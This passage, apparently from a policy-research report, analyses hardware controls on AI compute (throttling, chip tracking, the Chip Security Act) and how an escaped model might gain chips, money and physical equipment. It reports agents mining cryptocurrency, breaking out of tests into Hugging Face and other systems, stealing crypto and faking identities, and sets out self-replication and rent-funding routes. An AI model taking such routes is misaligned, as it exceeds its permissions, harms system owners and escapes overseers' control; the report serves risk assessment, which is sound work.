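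The controls would take up a trivial share of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. No single control slows both stages much, so an operator would need at least two. In the simulated prefill runs, the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds on an A100. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error. Of six programs unrelated to language models, all but one slowed far less than the targeted work. The exception was a physics simulation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed almost everything.

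An 80% cut leaves a fifth of the speed. That is a weak limit on work that a model can split up, since five times as many throttled chips would make up for it, as would about a year and a half of efficiency gains at threefold a year. But slowing decode also slows each stream, and extra chips can't easily restore that speed. If the same cut applied to the Blackwell rack, a stream would fall from 127 tokens per second to about 25, and the plan with 100 million dependent tokens would take about six weeks instead of nine days.

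The study assumes that neither the model nor a human attacker, even one with physical access, can alter the chip, and that no software can reach the controls. Its claim that nobody can bypass the throttle follows largely from these assumptions. It also leaves detection to others, so the controls would not throttle a model that never looks suspicious.

Ma and Forzani argue that a model couldn't recover much speed by rewriting its own programs, because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware. But they did not have a model try. AI agents helped set the recent RSA records by adapting existing software, which is a reason to test the claim with a model before relying on the 80% figure. All the throttling results also come from simulation of an older chip, though Ma and Forzani expect the pattern to hold on newer ones.

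The six proposals compare as follows.

| Mechanism | Does it limit the model itself? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | No, only where owners can keep chips | Software exists and runs on real chips |
| Expiring licence | Yes, but only when the licence runs out | Needs research |
| Counting operations | Only if the chip stops at a set number | Counters exist, but not secure ones |
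| Guarantee processor | Yes, for rules about instructions and data | No working prototype |
| Slow links between groups | It limits training, and hardly affects running a model | Nvidia has sold chips with a mild version |
| Throttling | Yes, once someone triggers it | Simulation only |

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to slow a chip down for one kind of work. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying the graphics cards that gamers wanted, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said nobody could remove the limiter because the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) checked one another.

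Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining with its graphics cards lasted about 15 months. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that turned the limiter off in some configurations. By August, independent programmers had mining software that reached about 70% of full speed on later cards with a revised limiter. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia and demanded, among other things, that the company remove the limiter. In May the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the restriction.

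None of this required opening a chip. The weak points were the manufacturer's release process, its computer network and the limiter's need to distinguish mining from the card's other work. The miners had fairly modest means, far short of those of the state hackers that the SL5 draft addresses, and a frontier model can probably search for such weaknesses faster than the miners could.

However, Nvidia's mining limiter was a commercial product with little at stake, and it had to leave games completely unaffected, whereas some inconvenience could be acceptable in a security mechanism. The Princeton throttle works without recognising the workload, because it slows anything that depends heavily on the restricted part of memory. The mining limiter is therefore good evidence against controls that rely on firmware and pattern recognition, but weaker evidence against circuits that software can't reach.

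### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just outside the rule. It was essentially as fast as the H100 at AI arithmetic, but it exchanged data with other chips in the same machine at 400 GB per second instead of 900.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Its technical report, from December 2024, puts the total at 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research. DeepSeek's engineers designed the model and the training software together to suit the slow links. They scheduled most data transfers to happen while the chips were calculating, and they limited how many machines each token's data had to reach.

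This required using 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication. That share overstates the effect of the export rule, since training on unrestricted chips also needs communication.

The engineers raised e without tampering with the hardware. Every H800 still moved at most 400 GB per second when V3 was finished, so R stayed at the limit. The cap also left a margin of only 2.25, which is less than a year of ordinary algorithmic progress by most of the earlier estimates. The US government had already replaced the link-speed test with one based on computing performance in October 2023, before V3 was finished, which brought the H800 under the restrictions.

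### Training over ordinary internet links

The H800's links were slower than the H100's but still very fast. A fixed set would use links hundreds or thousands of times slower, and the best evidence on links that slow comes from training models over the internet.

In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small models with eight groups, it worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on one trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines on three continents took part at once.

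By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 55 times as much. INTELLECT-1's training over the internet shows that the method works outside the laboratory, but not that it works for a frontier model. Each group has to hold a whole copy of the model, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Learning may also become less efficient as the number of groups grows.

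If it did work at full scale, the 500-fold cut in communication would make the cap a minor obstacle. In the earlier example, groups connected at 1 Gbit/s would spend less than four days exchanging changes to a trillion-weight model, instead of five years.

A tighter cap might still restrict training. At 1 Mbit/s, the same exchanges would take ten years even with the improved method, although compressing the data would shorten this. A link of that speed can carry about 31,000 tokens of plain text per second, enough for a small group of chips to serve many users. A regulator who wanted to restrict training without stopping inference would therefore need to base the cap on how much text the group has to send out, not on what training normally requires. Reinforcement learning could be harder to restrict, because much of it consists of writing and grading answers, which separate groups can do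 with little contact.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on tracking chips, the simplest mechanism. Before he introduced a bill, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which eight members of the House introduced in May 2025, would require only tracking, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

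The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the act in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that Senate leaders would attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two related measures, one on chip sales to China and one on chipmaking equipment. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed and reports that leaders expected to release the full package within days. As of December 4, the act was not yet law.

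The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the mechanism need not be a feature of the chip. Commerce chooses it, and periodic audits at the customer's site or a location check would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks a year is too long and objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. This objection seems fair, since nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

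The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause from the 2025 version of the act under which nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Supporters say the act forbids kill switches, but this clause is narrower, and a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has said publicly that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in technical discussions that they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry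 Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's public statements about smuggling have also changed. In spring 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). When senators questioned him on December 3, 2026, he said he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

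Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Still, the largest chipmaker's plan to require location checks of its own customers is strong evidence that such checks are feasible.

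### Should governments require these mechanisms?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 to 7 billion. If those chips had as much memory as an H100, they could hold 20,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. A chipmaker earns the same from a chip wherever it ends up, so it has little commercial reason to check where its chips go, and it can end a voluntary tracking scheme whenever it wants. The fund also argues that tracking would let the United States sell to more countries, because it would no longer have to refuse sales to a whole region for fear of smuggling.

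Trade associations reply that foreign customers may prefer chips without tracking, and that chips in many data centres cannot answer a signal because the sites have no outside connection. The bill allows audits to address the second problem, but this means that offline sites, where a regulator can see least, depend on the kind of inspection that Rehman criticises.

A location check also cannot directly stop a smuggler, who can keep the chip disconnected and still use it. The manufacturer can learn from the missing response which customer to investigate, but the penalty has to come from a court or a refusal to sell more chips.

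Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies only weakly to a location check, which gives nobody control over the chip, and much more strongly to expiring licences, guarantee processors and throttles. Each of those three needs a key or trigger that can slow or stop a chip from outside, and whoever steals it could disable everyone's computers, including those in hospitals and banks. Designers have to take such a theft seriously now that AI models can cheaply break into a hardened test network. They could require several authorities to approve each command, which would make theft harder but also delay a real emergency stop.

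Those are also the mechanisms that could restrain a model, so governments can't put off the choice by requiring location checks alone. The March version of the act calls for techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, so Commerce probably couldn't require a guarantee processor, because nobody has built one. If governments want that option in the early 2030s, someone has to pay for prototypes now and let skilled attackers try to break them.

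## Acquiring more money and compute

Even if chipmakers start building such controls soon, most chips will lack them for years. A model that got out of its own data centre could use any of those chips it managed to rent or break into. In the earlier example, a model with 100 chips needed another 600 to finish its search in time. The cap on the room doesn't make those 600 any harder to get, so a developer who relies on the cap needs separate evidence that the model couldn't easily get them.

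The model would also need weights to run on the new chips. It could copy out its own, which a capped data link would slow down, or download an open-weight model.

### Two routes to more chips

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse the renting route. They describe an AI agent that earns money, pays for its own computing and starts copies of itself, all without a human operator. Such an agent can fund itself when, over the same period,

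**expected income ≥ inference + tools + cloud rental + transaction fees + failed attempts**

The company hosting the agent could still shut it down, no matter how much money the agent had. Running copies with other hosts would protect against that, and the group of copies would survive as long as new ones started faster than hosts shut down old ones.

The other route is to break into machines and run on them without permission. The two routes share their last steps.

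| Route | Step | What it takes | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | Earn money | Work that someone will pay for, or theft | Identity checks on freelance sites, unreliable work |
| Renting | Hold and spend it | A bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Banks require a legal identity |
| Renting | Rent chips | A provider that accepts the customer and the payment | Identity checks, high prices, shortages |
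| Breaking in | Find a target | A server with suitable chips that the agent can reach | Few such servers face the internet |
| Breaking in | Gain access | Hacking skill | Firewalls, patched software, security staff |
| Both | Start the model | The weights, disk space and enough chip memory | Too little memory, a slow link |
| Both | Keep running | Regular payment, or concealment | Closed accounts, an owner who notices |

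Identity checks are weaker than they look in the table. Qu and colleagues point out that anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, and that some cloud companies and sellers of model access take cryptocurrency. An agent could also buy a verified account, since the sellers who supply Chinese companies with Claude accounts would presumably sell to an agent too.

### What one copy costs

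The 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 fit on eight H100 chips, which have 640 GB of memory in total. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s from cloud providers in May 2026. At that rate, eight would cost $20 to $32 an hour, or $14,400 to $23,040 for a 30-day month. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also from May, reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

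Suppose that clients pay at the end of each month and that the provider wants the next month's rent in advance. The income each copy needs then depends on how fast the group is meant to grow:

| Aim | Monthly income needed per copy |
|---|---|
| Keep one copy running | $14,400 to $23,040 |
| Double the number of copies each month | $28,800 to $46,080 |
| Double it even though providers shut down half the copies each month and their earnings are lost | $57,600 to $92,160 |

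In the last row, each surviving copy has to pay for four copies. If the number of copies started at one and doubled every month for a year, there would be 4,096 copies on about 33,000 chips, which would cost $59 million to $94 million a month to rent.

These incomes would be high for one worker, but eight H100s can do the work of many. Once the weights are loaded, 140 GB of memory is left for the KV cache, enough for about 33 conversations of 128,000 tokens each. If each conversation is a separate agent working on its own job, the rent is 61 to 97 cents per agent per hour, or $436 to $698 a month. Each agent would write roughly 12 tokens per second by the bandwidth formula used earlier, or about a million a day, which is close to Epoch's estimate for the average Meta employee.

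Qu and colleagues mention one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is only 4 to 6% of a week's rent on eight H100s, but more than one agent's share of the rent, which is $102 to $163. Thirty-three such agents could cover the full rent if their 66,000 posts a week attracted 33 times as many readers.

### What agents can earn

The best available sign of AI agents' earning power is the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

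Suppose every project pays $200 and clients pay only for professional-quality work. An attempt then earns $5 on average at the 2025 score and $83 at the new one. To break even on the rent for eight H100s, each of the 33 agents would have had to attempt between 87 and 140 projects a month at the old score, compared with five to nine at the new one. Twice as many attempts at the new score would cover the rent on another eight H100s.

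The calculation favors the agent in several ways. The weights of Fable 5.2 are not public, and the model may need much more hardware than Kimi K2.6. The agent also receives its projects as part of the index, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, and clients will complain if more than half the work they receive is unusable. Qu and colleagues add that no good benchmark measures income and running costs together, and that agents still lose track of long jobs as small errors build up.

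Competition may be the bigger problem. A client who wants work that an AI can do could pay the developer directly to use the model, so the price of such work should fall towards the cost of running the model. A rogue copy renting compute at market prices would then have little money left to expand. It would do better with stolen chips, which cost it nothing, or with stolen money.

### Tests of self-replication

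The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) was an early attempt to measure the separate skills involved. Its 20 families of tasks covered obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, succeeded at least once in ten attempts more than half the time on 15 of the families. If the attempts are independent, a 7% success rate per attempt is enough to produce that result. Models of that time still struggled to pass identity checks, and the institute did not test the skills together from start to finish.

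In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of keeping a service available on a cluster of machines while an automatic process kept shutting down the service's running instances. The agent could succeed only by setting up a new, separate deployment of itself. Of 21 model set-ups, 18 launched at least one extra instance in some runs, but only seven ever completed the new deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a 70% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 started more than three instances, more than the job needed, in 90% of its runs.

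This is weak evidence about acquiring compute, because the agents already had permission to use the cluster and the task told them to keep the service running. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, were also old by then.

The study by Air and colleagues, published in May by Palisade Research, was the first to combine hacking with copying a model. The agent had to break into a server with one easy flaw and no defences, then install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models installed copies of themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open Qwen model instead.

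| Model | Release | Runs | Refusals | Success rate when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open model | 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open model | 59 | 11 | 33% |

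For most of these models, breaking into the server was easier than leaving a working copy on it. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two.

Air and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to the first copy and did not intervene again. Each copy broke into the next machine and started a new copy there, and each machine it broke into had a different flaw. The three jumps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total.

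The test did not require agents to find vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck in practice. Each agent knew the address of its target, and each target had chips with enough memory. Air and colleagues also acknowledge that real servers have defences and seldom store login details where the test targets did. These differences matter less now than they did in May, at least for the best closed models, because GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened network in every run.

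### Agents that used machines without permission

Some agents have already used compute without permission. The clearest case comes from *Let It Flow* (December 2025), a technical report on training an agent model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers at first suspected an outside attacker or a misconfigured network. They then traced the traffic to the agent, which had mined cryptocurrency on some of its training chips and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine without being prompted to do either.

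Mining turns compute directly into money, so in principle it could start the renting route without any clients. It probably earned very little in this case. The report doesn't give an amount, but Ethereum, for years the obvious currency to mine on such chips, had stopped using mining in 2022.

The largest case happened in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents left a test environment during evaluations of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also used a customer's machine at Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack.

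Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

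One of these runs is directly relevant to renting compute. Claude Mythos 5 wanted a phone number to open an account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. All of them failed, but it still reached its goal by finding a free email provider that made the phone number unnecessary.

In another test, an agent that needed to pay a transaction fee took the money from a stranger's account, according to Tom's Hardware (*Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*). Identity checks can fail too. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further disclosures by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in August, including one about an agent that faked identities to plant malware.

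None of these companies reported that a model had copied itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test problems, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Several of the tests ran with the usual safeguards switched off. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what agents can do when compute or money would help with a task than of a general drive to acquire either. This distinction may not matter much for a compute cap, because an agent that takes extra chips to finish its assigned work has still exceeded the cap.

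### Scarce hardware, closed accounts and detection

The largest models need machines that few people have at home or leave open to the internet, which limits how much compute an AI could gain by breaking into computers. Each copy in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. If every copy made another each hour, there would be 17 million after a day, about as many as there are H100-equivalents in the world. Machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough would run out long before then. The number of these machines limits the spread much more than the speed of copying does, and nobody has published a good count of them.

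Scarcity protects less well against small models. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month. It is much less capable than today's best models, but later models of the same size will be more capable.

Providers can also close accounts, and a cloud company can switch off a rented machine within seconds of deciding to, but it first needs a reason. A customer who pays on time and runs a language model on eight H100s looks like thousands of others, so renting may attract no attention until the copy does something harmful. Closing accounts one by one also works poorly against customers who keep spare accounts, as Anthropic found with Alibaba. Cloud companies would do better if they shared information about suspicious customers, and the threat of losing access matters more while spare chips are hard to find.

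Owners should find stolen compute easier to notice, since their own work slows down and their bills go up. The record is mixed:

- Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught the mining, although the developers needed some time to work out the cause.
- Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, five days after agents first ran code on its systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, twelve days after they had reached the internet.
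- OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about related activity on June 27. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- Of the three organisations that Claude models broke into, Anthropic had reached two by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, three months before.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intrusion. In that time, a stolen server with eight H100s could generate about 340 million tokens at the speeds estimated above. That is enough for a model as efficient as GPT-6.2 Astra to make about 120 attacks like the one on Zero Energy, at 2.8 million tokens each. Detection after ten days would stop a project that needs one server for a year, but would come too late to prevent most hacking.

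### Where the world's AI chips are

Most of the chips that an escaped model might use are outside the leading AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The laboratories inside Google and Meta each used perhaps half of what their parent companies owned. Together, the five laboratories probably had less than half of the world's total. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

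If half of the 16 million chips are outside the five laboratories, that half could run about a million copies of Kimi K2.6, at eight chips each. This is a rough figure because Epoch's unit measures arithmetic speed, not memory. A thousand copies would need 8,000 chips, or 0.05% of the 16 million. A developer can't plausibly argue that the world lacks the chips for that, so its argument has to rest on money, security and the vigilance of the chips' owners. A hundred thousand copies would need 800,000 chips, more than xAI had in total, and at that scale a chip shortage would start to support the developer's argument.

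Chips outside the laboratories may still be hard to reach. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. Much of the compute their laboratories don't use runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves Google's cloud customers. Companies this large have security teams and can check their customers' identities. Smaller cloud companies and badly protected servers are more likely to be the weak points, but Epoch's estimates don't show how many chips they have.

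The leading laboratories' share of the world's compute is growing. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years. But the total is almost 16 times as large by then, so the compute outside those two companies has grown about twelvefold.

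## Slow and scarce physical equipment

Even with unlimited chips, a model can change the physical world only through machines or people. An actuator is anything that turns a decision into physical change, such as a robot, a laboratory instrument or a factory. Actuators are slow compared with chips, and a capable model could use far more of them than exist.

A piece of equipment's cycle time is how long one run takes, and its throughput is how many samples it can process in a given time. An incubator that grows 100 dishes of cells for three days has a cycle time of three days and a throughput of about 33 dishes a day. A second incubator doubles the throughput, but each dish still takes three days. If a project needs ten such experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it takes at least 30 days, however many incubators the laboratory owns.

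### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a part that takes up a fraction p of the total time becomes s times faster, then

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for equipment. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about two hours, but the wait for equipment still takes 20 days, so the whole project becomes 4.98 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would only raise this to 5. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in thinking, which makes the project 3.6 times faster.

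The formula treats the 20 days as fixed, but a better model may also need less equipment time. If it cuts that time by a factor of q, the first term becomes (1 − p)/q. With q = 4, the equipment takes five days and the project becomes almost 20 times faster. Once thinking is fast, nearly all further acceleration must come from q. In the earlier inequality, R is equipment hours, and a higher q means a higher e.

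### Laboratories

*E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, while human cells in a dish divide about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is less than seven hours for the bacterium and about 20 days for the human cells. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives rough times for whole experiments: days or weeks for many cell cultures and chemical reactions, months for animals, and years or even decades for people. Scarce instruments add further delays, and researchers usually have to apply months ahead to use a synchrotron, a large X-ray source for studying the structure of materials.

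A clever experimenter can still save a great deal of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate substances kills a certain cell, and a test takes three days:

- Testing the candidates one after another takes about 500 tests on average, or four years.
- If a single test can cover a mixture of many candidates, the experimenter can rule out half of them each time. This takes ten tests, or 30 days.
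- The experimenter can also choose ten mixtures in advance, so that each candidate would produce a different pattern of results, and run all ten tests at once. This takes three days.

Reliably finding one candidate in 1,000 takes at least ten yes-or-no tests, because nine can distinguish only 2^9 = 512 candidates. Real tests sometimes give wrong results, so an experimenter would need more than ten, and no one can read a result before its test has finished.

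Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold often predicts in minutes a protein shape that used to take months of laboratory work to determine. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years. Where nobody has collected such data, a model has much less to learn from.

Automated laboratories raise throughput more than they shorten cycle times. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments and run them remotely in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory. GPT-5 tested over 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. This took only six rounds of experiments because the laboratory could run thousands of mixtures at once. People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures. In 2025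 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that a system called Robin had proposed a drug for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the data, while people did all the laboratory work.

A model that can order experiments over the internet doesn't need its own laboratory. Its R is whatever capacity outside laboratories will sell it, so a developer can't estimate R by counting only its own instruments.

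### Amodei and his critics

Amodei asks how much more intelligence would speed up a task, and what holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five factors:

| Factor | Example | How intelligence could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Find a test in a dish that replaces one on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have more theories than data to test them | Speed up construction of a bigger accelerator |
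| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Hardly at all |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | Not at all |

The human constraints assume a well-behaved AI, since one willing to break laws or harm people would not be limited by them in the same way. Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around most of them.

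He thinks that more talented researchers could speed up the most important discoveries in biology by a factor of ten or more. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up means at most a tenth of the present time is irreducible. His best evidence is CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Waiting for cells to grow can't explain much of a delay that long. He also observes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on long searches. Many of them, he adds, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

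Some critics think Amodei overstates the limits. One commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues that AI could become far more powerful than the best human researchers and greatly expand its own computing power. The commenter doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who conjectures that intelligence has diminishing returns. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so beyond some point any improvement is marginal. He thinks people are not yet at that bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall.

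The search for one substance among 1,000 is consistent with both views. With a fixed set of tests, efficiency has a maximum, as Chollet expects, and an analyst can calculate it. But that limit would change if someone invented a test that takes three minutes or gives 100 possible results, and such inventions are much harder to rule out. A claim that some project needs at least a year of laboratory time should therefore specify which methods it assumes.

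### Robots

Factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place, repeating motions that an engineer programmed.

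Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate production for five types of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

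Humanoid robots matter most for replacing human labour because they can work in places built for people. Manufacturers shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which cites Counterpoint, a market research firm.

Few humanoid robots do useful physical work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, with more than 60% going to entertainment, research and training-data collection, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. About 4,000 humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses in those six months, while factories installed around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots.

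In June, the Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (潮新闻, 2026) described a factory robot from the sewing-technology company Aitu that took ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to a table at a trade fair. Aitu's chief executive said the robot could only load and unload machines, at 20 to 30% of a person's efficiency, and needed a different hand for each kind of job. Cloth is unusually hard to handle. Too much force distorts it and too little fails to pick it up, according to *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026). But tightening a screw is also difficult, according to an engineering professor quoted by 潮新闻, because the robot has to line up the thread and adjust for nuts that don't quite fit.

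If all 4,000 humanoids worked at Aitu's rate, they would replace 800 to 1,200 people working the same hours. Buyers expect the robots to improve. The carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories during 2026, which would be over half of the nine-month world total.

### Factories, power plants and chip fabs

Making more robots takes factories, and those factories need electricity and chips. The construction times differ widely:

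| Facility | Time to build |
|---|---|
| Robot or car factory in China | Usually 10 to 12 months, 6 to 9 at best |
| Robot or car factory in the West | 2 years or more, or 6 to 10 months to convert an existing car plant |
| Large solar farm | About 1 to 2 years |
| Gas power plant | About 2 to 3 years, plus any wait for turbines |
| Nuclear reactor | About 5 to 6 years in China, and about 10 for each of the two newest at Vogtle in the United States |
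| Advanced chip factory (fab) | About 2 years in Taiwan, and over 3 for TSMC's first in Arizona |

The factory times come from Denain and Rivière. In their best Chinese example, Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

Builders can save time by using existing buildings and equipment. Elon Musk's xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers. This works only while spare buildings and turbines are available.

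Denain and Rivière find that most components of a humanoid robot are plentiful, but high-precision reducers are scarce. A reducer is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Their reference humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry uses any. That is still 30 times the number made in 2025. Factories can make reducers without the clean rooms that chips require, so the limit could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were strong enough.

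They then imagine that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and might plausibly make 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. IDC (2026), another market research company, forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030 without such a jump in ability.

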